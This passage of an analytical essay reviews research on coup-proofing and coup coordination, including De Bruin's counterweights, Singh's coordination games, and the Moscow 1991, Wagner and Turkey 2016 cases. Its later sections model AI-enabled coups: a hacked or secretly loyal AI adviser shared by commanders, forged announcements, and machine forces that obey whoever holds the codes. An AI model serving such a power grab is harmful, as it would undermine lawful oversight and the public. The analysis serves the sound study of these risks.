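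Asad reportedly ordered two other forces into Damascus to reinforce the Republican Guard: the Special Forces, whose commander supported him, and parts of the 3rd Armoured Division, an army unit that he had placed under loyal officers near the city. The Special Forces and the Republican Guard deployed on the night of 26 February 1984. A long standoff followed, and on 30 March Rifaat ordered his Defense Companies into the city in force. During these weeks the sheikhs of the Murshidiyya, an Alawite community, reportedly told their followers to quit the Defense Companies. The confrontation ended when the brothers met and Rifaat accepted Asad's authority.

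Asad put Rifaat and other senior officers on a plane to Moscow in late May. Rifaat later lived in comfortable exile in Geneva. Asad cut the core of the Defense Companies down to an ordinary army division on ordinary pay.

The threat came from the counterweight itself, an example of the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Rifaat had the largest single force in the city and some of the best equipment in the country, but several other services were prepared to fight him. Nobody knows who would have won, because the two sides never fought it out. If the reports about the sheikhs are right, strength was not the only thing that mattered, because soldiers left Rifaat's well-equipped force when their religious leaders told them to.

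### What De Bruin found

The survival of three regimes is weak evidence that counterweights prevent coups, since Quinlivan picked regimes that had survived. Erica De Bruin of Hamilton College tried to fix this problem by examining both failed and successful coups. In an interview about her book for the blog Duck of Minerva, she objects that many earlier studies looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which makes it hard to know whether counterbalancing kept them there (De Bruin 2021).

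De Bruin also needed better data. In a description of the project for the IPRA Foundation, she complained that existing collections were inconsistent about which forces they included and covered too few countries and years. Her State Security Forces dataset, which De Bruin (2021) presented in the *Journal of Peace Research*, draws on more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources. It covers 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and records who commands each force, how it is staffed and equipped, and where it is deployed. These details let her judge whether a force could serve as a counterweight and count the potential counterweights in each country. Even a large border police force would presumably be a poor candidate if it had rifles and no presence near the capital.

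In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) used these data to compare countries with one another and over time, and added sixteen case studies. She found that counterweights make coups less likely to succeed but don't deter attempts. She also found that creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year, which she attributes to resentment in the army. Her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, develops these results further.

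A ruler's risk of being overthrown in a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. In an invented example, a ruler faces a 4% chance of an attempt each year, and an attempt has a 50% chance of success, so the annual risk of overthrow is 2%. Creating a new guard cuts the chance of success to 30% but doubles the chance of an attempt for the first year. The risk rises to 2.4% in that year and then falls to 1.2%, so the ruler benefits only if he or she stays in power through the first year.

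The kind of force also matters. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found that new popular militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police show no statistically significant relationship with it. In her case comparison, Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba, who built paramilitary police, had more success than Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana, who built a presidential guard, or Modibo Keita in Mali, who built a militia. Ghana fits the statistics poorly, since presidential guards are not among the forces that seem to provoke attempts. One case can easily depart from an average, but Ghana is a reason not to assume that police are always the safer choice and militias always the riskier one.

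De Bruin also checked whether military strength could explain her results. She found that it correlated only weakly with coup success and with counterbalancing. These correlations are for the strength of a country's armed forces as a whole. A coup depends on how strong the plotters are compared with the people who fight them, so the weak correlations don't show that strength is unimportant in a coup.

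### Obstacles to plotting, or reasons to resist

Rival armed services might defeat coups by making them harder to organise. Army officers meet all the time without arousing suspicion, but the heads of separate services rarely do. Plotters may therefore have to announce the coup without first securing other commanders' agreement, and hope those commanders publicly support it. A coup is then partly a coordination game, in which each commander's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do.

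De Bruin prefers another explanation, that members of the counterweight have their own reasons to fight. If the coup succeeds, the new rulers inherit an armed service that the old ruler might use to stage a rebellion, so they have a motive to disband or demote it. The plotters can promise to leave it alone, but the bargain fails because nothing would hold them to it once they were in power, which is known as a commitment problem.

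Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let V be the value to the members of keeping their position, D the harm they suffer if they fight and lose, q the chance that the new rulers would keep the force intact, and p the chance that resistance succeeds. If they stay out, they can expect qV. If they resist, they can expect pV − (1 − p)D. They therefore resist when

p > (qV + D) / (V + D)

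With V = 10 and D = 5, a force that is certain the new rulers will disband it (q = 0) fights if its chance of winning is above one third. A force that is 80% confident of keeping its position (q = 0.8) fights only if its chance is above 87%. If the chance of winning is between these two thresholds, whether the force fights depends on how likely it thinks it is to keep its position under the new rulers.

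De Bruin's case studies of twelve failed coup attempts and four successful ones include attempts against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama. Commitment problems, including the threat of resistance, mattered much more in these cases than coordination failures. The sixteen cases are a small selection of coups against counterbalanced rulers, so they do not show how often such coups succeed.

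Her finding that attempts do not become rarer is awkward for both explanations. Fewer plots should reach an open attempt if separate services make plotting very difficult, but also if plotters expect armed resistance. Resentment among soldiers might cancel out the deterrent, or rulers who build counterweights might face more plots to begin with. The case studies are therefore better evidence for her explanation, though they depend on what participants later chose to say about their motives.

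Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, wanted a more game-theoretic treatment. Emily VanMeter, reviewing it for The Strategy Bridge, thought De Bruin had not fully worked out the role of incomplete information, and saw signs in the case studies that the different sides hid things from one another. Her criticism seems right, because p in the formula above is the members' estimate of their chances, and a plotter who can mislead them doesn't have to be stronger than they are.

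Counterweights such as presidential guards may also foil a coup without defeating the plotters, simply by getting the leader to safety. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) examines what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017. Coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and capture was less likely where the regime had already created a presidential guard.

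### Why other studies disagree

In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), Jonathan Powell also expected that counterbalancing the army with rival forces would make coups harder to organise. He expected larger military budgets to have a more mixed effect, because they give soldiers less reason to plot but make the army more capable. According to *Coup-proofing: Latent Concept and Measurement*, however, he found no significant relationship between the number of effective ground combat organisations and either coup attempts or their outcomes. The article describes findings on counterbalancing as inconsistent, varying with the type of force, the data and the stage of the coup.

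Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, examined how rival armed services affect coups because a recent study had found no effect. Powell (2017) later listed their article among those showing that counterbalancing can reduce the likelihood of coups. He also listed his own 2012 study, which is hard to reconcile with its null result for ground combat organisations. His work therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that this measure of counterbalancing did not predict coups.

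Measurement probably explains a good deal of the disagreement. Political scientists usually calculate an "effective number" of organisations as

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + ...)

where each s is one organisation's share of the total. Two equal forces give N = 2. An army of 90,000 with a guard of 10,000 gives only 1.22, which is close to having no guard at all. If every division or brigade in Quinlivan's figures counts equally, Saudi Arabia comes out at about 2 and Syria at about 1.5. But Syria's small parallel forces sat next to the capital, where they could stop a coup. A measure based on size alone would miss this, and would give full marks to a second army stationed on a distant border. De Bruin's data include command and deployment, so her count should come closer to the thing that matters. It has the opposite weakness that a simple count treats a strong counterweight and a feeble one alike.

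Studies also differ in which coups they try to explain. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), using data on the Middle East and North Africa, found that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers are plotting, because the two groups have different motives and opportunities. Counterbalancing, which is meant to obstruct coordination, does not work equally well against both. If a study combines both kinds of coup, its estimate will be an average that depends on how many of each are in the data.

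The hardest problem is that threatened rulers build more counterweights, so counterweights would appear alongside coup attempts even if they caused none. Powell (2017) cites Belkin and Schofer (2003), an early source for this point, for the observation that vulnerable leaders set "mutually suspicious" military organisations against one another.

To see how misleading this can be, imagine 100 countries in which new forces have no effect on coups. Twenty are in crisis and have a 20% chance of a coup attempt in the coming year, and the other 80 have a 2% chance. Half the rulers in crisis create a new force, as do 4 of the other 80. About 15% of the countries with a new force will then have a coup attempt, compared with 4% of the rest, so a useless measure will seem to more than triple the risk. Even if new forces really halved the risk, the rate in countries that had them would be about 7%,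 still higher than the 4% elsewhere.

Researchers can try to compare countries facing a similar risk of a coup, but they don't agree on how to measure that risk. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, tested 66 proposed causes of coups without an accepted baseline model to start from. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. A ruler can see all of these warning signs and may well respond by creating a guard. De Bruin believes that new forces provoke coup attempts, but she acknowledges that her data can't rule out the alternative, in which rulers at greater risk both create more forces and suffer more attempts.

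*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, November 2025) examines how failed coups affect counterbalancing in autocracies and argues that the timing of such measures is essential to their success. After a failed coup, the army may be too weak or discredited to object to a new guard. If so, some counterweights are created when doing so is unusually safe and others when it is unusually dangerous, which makes an average across both hard to interpret.

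The selection of attempts also distorts the finding on success, probably in the other direction. If a strong guard deters the plotters with the poorest prospects, its effect on a typical plot could be larger than its effect on the attempts researchers observe.

*The Myth of Coup-proofing* uses data from 1950 to 2013 on the Middle East and North Africa, the region of Quinlivan's three cases. It finds that sophisticated coup-proofing kept rulers in office longer while coup risk stayed high. Coups became less frequent over the period, but the article argues that officers' general propensity to stage them did not necessarily fall. This evidence suggests that a counterweight holds plotters off while it lasts but does little to reduce their discontent.

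Both De Bruin's cases and her statistics support the finding that counterweights make coups more likely to fail, which makes it her most credible result. The claim that new forces cause coup attempts is less credible.

### What counterbalancing costs

A ruler who divides his forces to guard against a coup usually makes them worse at fighting foreign enemies. Powell (2014) argues in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* that counterbalancing weakens a state's military by diverting resources and making it harder for its forces to work together. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) likewise argue in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that coup-proofing harms battlefield performance.

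Quinlivan traces the damage to the difficulty of using a parallel force together with the rest of the military, even though its individual units may be excellent, with better weapons, pay and training than the regular army. Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union before their 1973 war with Israel. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and two armoured divisions that it held back, so the divisions that opened its assault had surprise and a careful plan but not the best tanks. Most of Syria's T-62s fought later, in desperate attempts to break through. Iraq's chief of staff said that the Iraqi Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

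Counterweights can also turn a coup into a civil war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts are not particularly likely to start one, but that the risk is greater where an armed counterweight exists. She contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with a 1965 attempt there that escalated into civil war. This risk follows from her explanation of why counterweights work. If coups fail because some soldiers are willing to shoot at others, some coup attempts will end in prolonged fighting.

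Powell (2017) adds that the effect on civil conflict depends on how much the ruler fears a coup. Coup-proofing does the most harm when he expects one, because he is then reluctant to let his best troops leave the capital to fight a rebellion in the provinces.

### What this implies for plotters with better AI

A second armed service makes relative strength matter only if it is willing to resist. Return to the force that must decide whether to fight, and suppose that it has as many soldiers as the plotters. In the ratio form of the contest formula with k = 1, plotters whose AI makes each of their soldiers m times as effective as the rival's leave that rival with a chance of 1/(1 + m). With V = 10 and D = 5 as before, one can calculate how large m must be before the rival prefers to stay out:

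| Rival's chance of keeping its position under the new rulers | It resists if its chance of winning is above | AI ratio m at which it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 2 |
| 20% | 47% | 1.14 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 87% | 0.15 |

If a rival service expects the new rulers to disband it, the plotters need AI twice as effective as the service's own to keep it from resisting. If the service is fairly sure of its future, the plotters can have much worse AI and still face no resistance. These figures depend on invented values, but whatever the values, plotters need a larger advantage in AI when a service has more to lose from the coup. Giving better AI to a service with little to lose may therefore do almost nothing to stop a coup.

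Quinlivan's evidence on new tanks suggests that a regime that fears its army would probably give its best military AI to the guard before the regular forces. This would strengthen the ruler against the generals but increase the danger from whoever commands the guard. Nobody has observed this with AI. It is also uncertain how much being stationed near the capital would still help the guard. It helps now because armoured columns take time to arrive, but distance would not delay an attack through computer networks.

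The historical counterweights mostly protect rulers, which limits what we can learn from them. A presidential guard that answers to the president won't prevent a self-coup and may well carry it out. The national guard in the previous section's example, whose machines obey the law, would be a different kind of institution. De Bruin's book covers traditional military coups but not self-coups, and it focuses on countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she said she had never expected anyone to find the book relevant in the United States.

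The data count armed services and describe their equipment but don't measure how well one service would fight another, so they can't be used to estimate how large a technological lead plotters need. They also don't cover companies whose insiders control AI but no soldiers. The data end in 2010, and every force in them consisted of people with careers, comrades and a future to protect. In De Bruin's account, counterweights resist because of these interests, and an automated force might have none of them.

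## Why the stronger side does not always win a coup

Many of the soldiers who could stop a coup wait to see how it goes. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), explains why, using 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting other soldiers from their own army. Whether they manage this depends on what the other officers do. Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game won by whichever side makes its own success look certain, which may not be the side with more tanks.

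### Two commanders

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* says that Singh builds on a standard puzzle called the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. In a coup, the two people might be commanders. Commander A would like the plotters to win and commander B would like the government to survive, but both would hate to end up on opposite sides. With invented payoffs, A's first and B's second:

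| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the coup** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A backs the government** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The two stable outcomes are that both commanders back the coup or both back the government, because a commander who switched sides alone would be worse off. The table does not determine which outcome will happen, so each commander has to guess what the other will do.

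A backs the coup if he thinks B is more than 40% likely to back it, while B needs to think A is more than 60% likely to. So B will join a coup he dislikes if he is 70% sure that A is joining, and A will defend a government he dislikes if he thinks B will probably defend it.

If ending up on opposite sides means a bloody fight, worth −10 to each commander instead of 0, the thresholds move to 48% for A and 52% for B. The commanders' politics matter less the more they fear fighting each other.

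If B expects the new rulers to disband his force, as many of the services in De Bruin's cases did, joining a successful coup may be worth less to him than fighting it. He then backs the government whatever A does, and the game has only one stable outcome. Singh's theory fits best where officers expect to keep their careers whoever wins.

With a whole army in place of two commanders, strength comes back in. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, use a model in which the government falls if at least a share θ of the potential participants join the coup. A stronger government has a higher θ. Each participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and each sees θ with a small private error. As the errors shrink towards zero, the coup succeeds whenever

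θ ≤ b / (1 + b)

An officer who is undecided about joining a coup doesn't know how many others will join, so he treats every share from none to all as equally likely. If toppling the government takes a share θ of the potential participants, he puts the chance of success at 1 − θ. He is indifferent when b(1 − θ) = θ, where b is the benefit of success relative to the harm of failure. If success is as good as failure is bad, the plotters can topple any government that would fall to half of the potential participants. If success is three times as good, they can topple one that would fall only to three quarters. A government that could survive almost everyone's defection is safe in both cases. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have given this kind of prediction only limited support.

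### Ghana and the data on rank

Singh studied seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, according to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Most of the officers he interviewed, from both sides, said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) reports that they cited self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers, which pushed them towards the likely winner. Singh thinks coups are rarely bloody because officers do not want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause. Their testimony needs some discounting, because an officer who changed sides would rather say he was protecting his men than say he was frightened.

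At least one of the Ghanaian cases fits the theory poorly. Singh argues that plotters nearly succeeded in 1967 because they controlled the messages and left senior officers too unsure to oppose them. But mid-level officers loyal to the government then confronted and arrested the plotters. Beth Rabinowitz, who reviewed the book for The Strategy Bridge, reasonably takes this as a case where loyalty beat messaging.

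The cross-national evidence concerns rank. Singh separates coups from the top, usually by generals, from those in the middle, by majors and colonels who command the fighting units, and those at the bottom, by captains, lieutenants and enlisted men. He finds that the chance of success rises with the leader's rank. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. They divided plotters by political position instead of rank alone:

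| Leaders of the coup | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Officers inside the political elite, such as chiefs of staff and junta members | 76.4% |
| All other officers, mostly of middle and low rank | 29% |

Singh argues that generals do better than colonels at coups because they have the connections and authority to make a coup look like a settled matter. A theory based on firepower might predict the opposite, since colonels have the most direct control of the troops. However, a general can also give orders to more units than a colonel can, so strength could also explain why generals do better.

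Plotters also choose when to act. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so success rates measure how much risk they will accept. If captains accept worse odds than generals do, they will fail more often even if rank gives no advantage once a coup has begun.

Coups with broader participation also succeed more often. In the data that Baker and colleagues used, 71 of the 82 coups with broad support succeeded (87%), compared with 55% of the 559 they classed as neither strong nor weak. None of the 198 "weak" attempts succeeded, but that group consists of events coded as conspiracies, many of which presumably never became open attempts. The 87% figure also doesn't show that support made those coups succeed, because officers may have joined them when they already looked likely to succeed.

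### Battles and elections

Singh rejects two older explanations. In *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, Edward Luttwak treats a coup much like a battle, so the side with better tactics, secrecy and speed should win. Singh replies that both sides want to rule the country intact, and that the losers usually surrender or flee once the other side gains the advantage. The second explanation is that a coup is a violent election among officers and politicians, in which each side tries to convince the undecided that it is right.

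Public opinion sometimes predicts coups badly. The reviewer at Good Authority once called another coup in Lesotho unlikely because surveys showed that most citizens rejected military rule. Singh pointed to Mali as a counterexample, and the reviewer conceded the point.

Singh goes too far when he dismisses political belief. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from one country and that his data leave out everything before 1950. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, the conspirators told other officers that the whole army was with them, and many wavered while Hitler's fate was unknown. Once Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, the conspirators' claim was no longer believable, because everyone assumed ordinary soldiers would not turn against him.

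In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo. The army's leaders were divided, and some who were undecided had begun to lean towards the rebels. After the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down, its leaders could no longer support the rebels.

These cases fit a coordination game if the game accounts for political loyalty. Officers were guessing what other officers would do, and the best clue was what those others believed about Hitler or the emperor. Loyalty therefore affects a coup even when each officer only wants to be on the winning side.

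### Moscow, August 1991

The best example for Singh's argument is a coup attempt in which the weaker side won. On 19 August 1991, a committee of senior Soviet officials announced that it had taken over from Mikhail Gorbachev, whom it was holding at his holiday home in Crimea. The committee included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, and it had tanks in Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held the parliament building, supported by a crowd outside and a small number of soldiers who had come over to him.

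The commander of the air force opposed the coup, although The Strategy Bridge says that all the high-level officers supported it. Even so, the balance of force was never in doubt. Most other commanders neither attacked the parliament nor defended it.

Yeltsin's side tried to change what these commanders expected. In Singh's account, as Orbach relates it, Yeltsin and his allies persuaded the public and the army that the committee was a group of feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. This was largely misinformation, but it also reached the committee. Its members became almost certain that their troops would not obey, and they cancelled the assault on parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

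Military strength alone can't explain this, but popular support explains it better. Yeltsin had won an election two months earlier, and any assault would have meant killing civilians in front of foreign cameras. Some soldiers may have held back because they thought the order was wrong, regardless of who they expected to win. Those doubts still affected the outcome through expectations, because the committee had to guess how many of its men shared them.

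### The Wagner mutiny, June 2023

Yevgeny Prigozhin led the Wagner Group, a private military company that had fought for Russia in Ukraine. On 23 June 2023 he accused the defence ministry of attacking his camps and announced a march against its leaders. By the next morning his men had entered the southern city of Rostov-on-Don without a battle and held a major military headquarters there, and a column was driving towards Moscow.

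Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, but probably had fewer. The Russian armed forces were many times larger, but much of the army was in Ukraine. Wagner shot down several military aircraft during its march toward Moscow. Most of the ground troops near the route neither fought the column nor joined it.

Their inaction let Prigozhin get within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, by his own account, but he would have needed other commanders to join him to hold the capital. A general known for his good relations with Wagner appealed to the fighters on video to turn back. Vladimir Putin called the mutiny treason on television, and governors and politicians declared their loyalty to him. No senior commander publicly joined the mutiny. That evening Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus and turned his column around.

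Prigozhin's own message can't have helped him. He said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, and denied staging a coup, so officers who might have preferred him had no new government to rally to. Because he did not openly try to unseat the president, the mutiny may not count as a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition.

Military strength explains the end of Prigozhin's mutiny about as well as expectations do. He had no air force and may have thought he would lose a fight for Moscow. His advance is harder to explain by military strength, since a much larger army let a small force drive most of the way to the capital.

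### How much turnout is worth

The contest formula with k = 1 gave 2,000 plotters with a threefold AI advantage a 37.5% chance against 10,000 rival troops, assuming that all 10,000 would fight. If only one in twenty fights, the same AI advantage gives the plotters an effective strength of 6,000 against 500 soldiers, and their chance rises to 6,000/6,500, or 92%.

| Rival troops who fight | Plotters' chance with equal AI | Plotters' chance with threefold AI |
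|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| 5,000 | 28.6% | 54.5% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 75% |
| 500 | 80% | 92.3% |

To have a 92% chance of beating all 10,000 troops, the plotters would need AI that made each of them worth sixty ordinary soldiers instead of three. Keeping nineteen in twenty of those troops out of the fight would therefore help the plotters as much as a twentyfold improvement in military AI.

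The same calculation applies to the plotters' own soldiers. If only one in twenty obeys and all the rivals fight, the plotters have about a 3% chance of winning. The coup committee in Moscow feared something like this in 1991.

### AI and what officers expect

Nobody has yet shown that AI determined what officers expected during a coup, so the following argument is inferred from how coordination games work. In a simple example, ten commanders lean towards a coup but differ in how many others must join before they do. The first will join alone, the second once one other has publicly joined, the third once two have, and so on. Without interference, all ten join. But if the second commander's announcement never reaches the rest, the third still sees only one supporter, and the coup stops at two.

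A forged announcement could keep a coup growing when it would otherwise stall. Suppose the second commander is loyal to the government and would never join. A convincing fake announcement in his name would bring in the third commander, then the fourth, and the coup would gather supporters until he managed to deny it.

Being better at intercepting, blocking or forging messages could matter far more than being better at fighting. The plotters' AI has to defeat whatever protects and verifies the army's communications, perhaps for only a few hours.

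Some ways of checking who sent a message don't depend on whose AI is better. A commander who has agreed a secret code with his colleagues in advance, or who signs his messages digitally, is protected from impersonation as long as nobody steals the code or the key. Even an AI that imitates his voice perfectly can't guess a long random key. But a signature proves only who sent a message, and a general who has joined the plotters can sign a false claim that everyone else has joined too.

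Rival communication channels also help a government resist a coup. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, much as plotters should under Singh's theory. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach concludes that neither side in a modern country can expect to silence the other, and that coups now resemble election campaigns more than Singh allows. The coup's failure doesn't refute Singh's theory as a whole. *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* (Aslan, 2020) compared the 2016 attempt with those of 1960, 1962 and 1963, of which only the 1960 attempt succeeded, and found considerable support for treating them as coordination games.

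A call like Erdoğan's would persuade fewer people if everyone knew that AI could fake it. If officers stopped believing anything they saw, whichever side gains from inaction would benefit. This would help plotters who already hold the capital and only need the rest of the army to stay put, but hurt plotters like Prigozhin, who need others to join them.

Better information for everyone might not change the outcomes of coups much. Baker and colleagues used their model to estimate how past coups would have turned out if information had been more reliable, by one standard deviation on a national index. The number of successful coups rose only from 173 to 173.4. The number of broadly supported coups that failed fell from three to about one, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion. In the model, officers' information is sometimes wrong but never slanted towards one side, so the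 result does not cover deliberate deception.

### One adviser for every commander

In Forethought's scenario of a conventional coup, the plotters hack an AI adviser that most of the armed forces use. Commanders who rely on a single adviser are much easier to mislead all at once. Suppose five commanders use separate sources, each with an independent 20% chance of wrongly reporting that the coup has succeeded. There is about a 6% chance that a majority are misled and a 0.03% chance that all five are. If all five rely on one AI adviser with the same 20% chance of error, there is a 20% chance that all five are misled.

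An AI adviser shared by five commanders would be dangerous even to those who distrust it. In a coordination game like this, a commander who suspects that the adviser's report is false may still act on it if he expects the other four to do so, which means all five can follow a report that none of them believes.

An AI adviser used by the whole officer corps would also be the most valuable system in which to plant a secret loyalty, because the plotters would not have to hack an adviser that was already loyal to them.

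An honest AI adviser could make coups harder. Davidson told AXRP that officers who oppose a coup can't safely meet to find out how many they are. If officers could privately tell an AI they trusted whether they would defend the constitution, and it published only the totals, loyal officers would learn whether they were the majority. But officers would have to trust the count, and anyone who could falsify it would have a very effective way to start a coup.

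### Forces that fight as ordered

Singh's officers hold back because they fear death, punishment and killing their comrades. A military robot may have none of these fears. If it fights for whoever commands it, regardless of who seems to be winning, the payoff table no longer applies to it. Every machine on both sides then fights, and the plotters in the example are back at 37.5%. Relative strength would matter more than it does in coups today.

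That holds only if the machines' designers want them to fight under all circumstances. The designers might instead program them to stand down when the chain of command is in dispute, as most of the AI does in the example Davidson gave on AXRP. If nineteen in twenty of the rival machines stood down and the plotters' did not, the odds would return to 92%, and no broadcast could change them. A rule meant to prevent bloodshed could therefore let whoever ignored it take the country.

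Expectations could also regain importance because a machine that obeys the lawful president needs some way to tell who that is. If it relies on official announcements or on what other units accept, forged messages could mislead it much as they mislead a colonel. If it relies on a secret key, possession of the key matters more than what anyone believes.

People may still decide when the machines fight, but the coordination game would then continue among a few commanders instead of thousands of officers and soldiers. A smaller group can reach an understanding more easily, and each commander would bring a far larger force to the side he chose.

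## Whether replacing soldiers and officials with AI removes the ruler's rivals

A ruler who replaced his officers and officials with AI might have nobody left who could resist him. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A ruler depends on other people to fight, police and administer for him.
2. Those people can form factions and act against him.
3. AI can do their work.
4. AI has no faction of its own.
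5. A ruler who automates their work therefore has no rivals at home, and needs only AI that is good enough to do it.

Forethought suggests that a new ruler could replace even the coup's loyal supporters. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a related fear that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

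The history of coups supports the first two premises, and the third depends on how good AI becomes. The fourth is less certain. Even if the fourth is true, the conclusion also requires that only the ruler controls the AI.

### Guards strong enough to be dangerous

Hafez al-Asad faced the guardianship dilemma with his brother Rifaat's Defense Companies. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that a stronger enemy makes a coup less attractive and can make the army more loyal, because officers who overthrow the government must then defeat its enemy themselves. They reject the reasoning of many scholars, who assumed that foreign enemies and rebels worsen the dilemma because the ruler has to strengthen the army to meet them. McMahon and Slantchev cite Piplani and Talmadge, who found that coups are less likely when a country is at war, and Arbatli and Arbatli, who found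 the same for crises.

Suppose a general values ruling the country at 10 and his present post at 4, and both are worth nothing to him if the enemy wins. A coup has a 50% chance of success, and he gets nothing if it fails.

| | Chance of beating the enemy if he stays loyal | Chance after a coup | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enemy | 95% | 90% | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Strong enemy | 60% | 30% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
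| Strong enemy, and a coup does the army no harm | 60% | 60% | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The general rebels if the enemy is weak. If the enemy is strong, he stays loyal even when the ruler gives him enough troops to raise the coup's chance of success to 70%, but he would rebel at 90%.

The last row is the most interesting if the guards are machines. A coup damages a human army because officers take sides and units leave the front. A machine army might keep fighting as before under whoever obtained its command codes. A war against a strong enemy would then no longer keep the general loyal. This is conjecture, but automation could remove a protection that rulers now have. If only the ruler can command the machines, the dilemma disappears because no general can use them to rebel.

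Soldiers can also betray a ruler by standing aside while outsiders overthrow him. Paine includes this option in *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, which models a dictator's choice between a personally loyal army and a professional one. He argues that competent soldiers may have little reason to save a ruler, because they can often expect to keep their jobs under the next one. Robots have no jobs to protect, but the people who know how to run them could expect to keep theirs, because any new ruler would need their skills.

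### Loyalty and competence

Capable subordinates are also risky because they are better at judging when to betray a ruler. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) models a dictator choosing a chief minister. Competent ministers can tell which plots are likely to succeed, so weak dictators often prefer incompetent ones, and their governments perform worse as a result.

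In an invented example, three plots in ten are strong enough to succeed. A minister gains 10 by joining a successful plot, loses 10 by joining a failed one, and gets 2 if he stays loyal. If he can't tell strong plots from weak ones, joining is worth −4 on average, so he never joins. If he can tell them apart perfectly, he joins the three in ten that are strong enough.

AI could end this trade-off between competence and loyalty if it has no aims of its own. It might recognise a winning plot as well as the best minister could, but have no reason to join. If it does have aims of its own, its competence makes it as dangerous as a clever minister. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies to AI what political scientists call the competence-control dilemma, in which people find it difficult to monitor or overrule an agent that works for them but knows far more than they do. A ruler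 who can't judge his AI's work probably can't judge the work of the engineers who maintain it either.

### Watching subordinates

In *The AI Autocrat*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) apply the trade-off to dictators, arguing that AI both strengthens and endangers them. A dictator can use AI to escape the trade-off in two ways, by watching his subordinates or by replacing them. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) says he calls these "agency alignment via monitoring" and "agency alignment via substitution" in an academic paper.

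Monitoring leaves subordinates in place but makes it harder for them to shirk or plot. AI can detect changes in an official's spending or meetings, and it doesn't rely on informants with interests of their own. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. But the officials it watched could still act together to weaken it. They put pressure on local governments, which began to roll the system back in 2019, apparently because it was too effective.

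Surveillance of officials also threatens a democratic check. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't fully see what they think or do. AI that combines records from separate systems closes this gap. Once it is capable enough, an illiberal leader needs nothing else to find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers.

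Predicting who is a threat is harder than keeping records, however. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) show why with an example in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat. In a population of a million, it will flag 99 of the 100 threats and 9,999 innocent people. If the authorities tolerate fewer false alarms, they miss more threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI can't remove this trade-off, in part because people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for.

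That objection is strong against predicting dissent across a whole population, but weaker against monitoring the people who could stage a coup. In an officer corps of 5,000 with 50 plotters, the same system would flag about 50 plotters and 50 innocent officers. A ruler might accept those odds and dismiss all 100. He would still have few past plots to train the system on, and officers learn to keep their phones out of the room.

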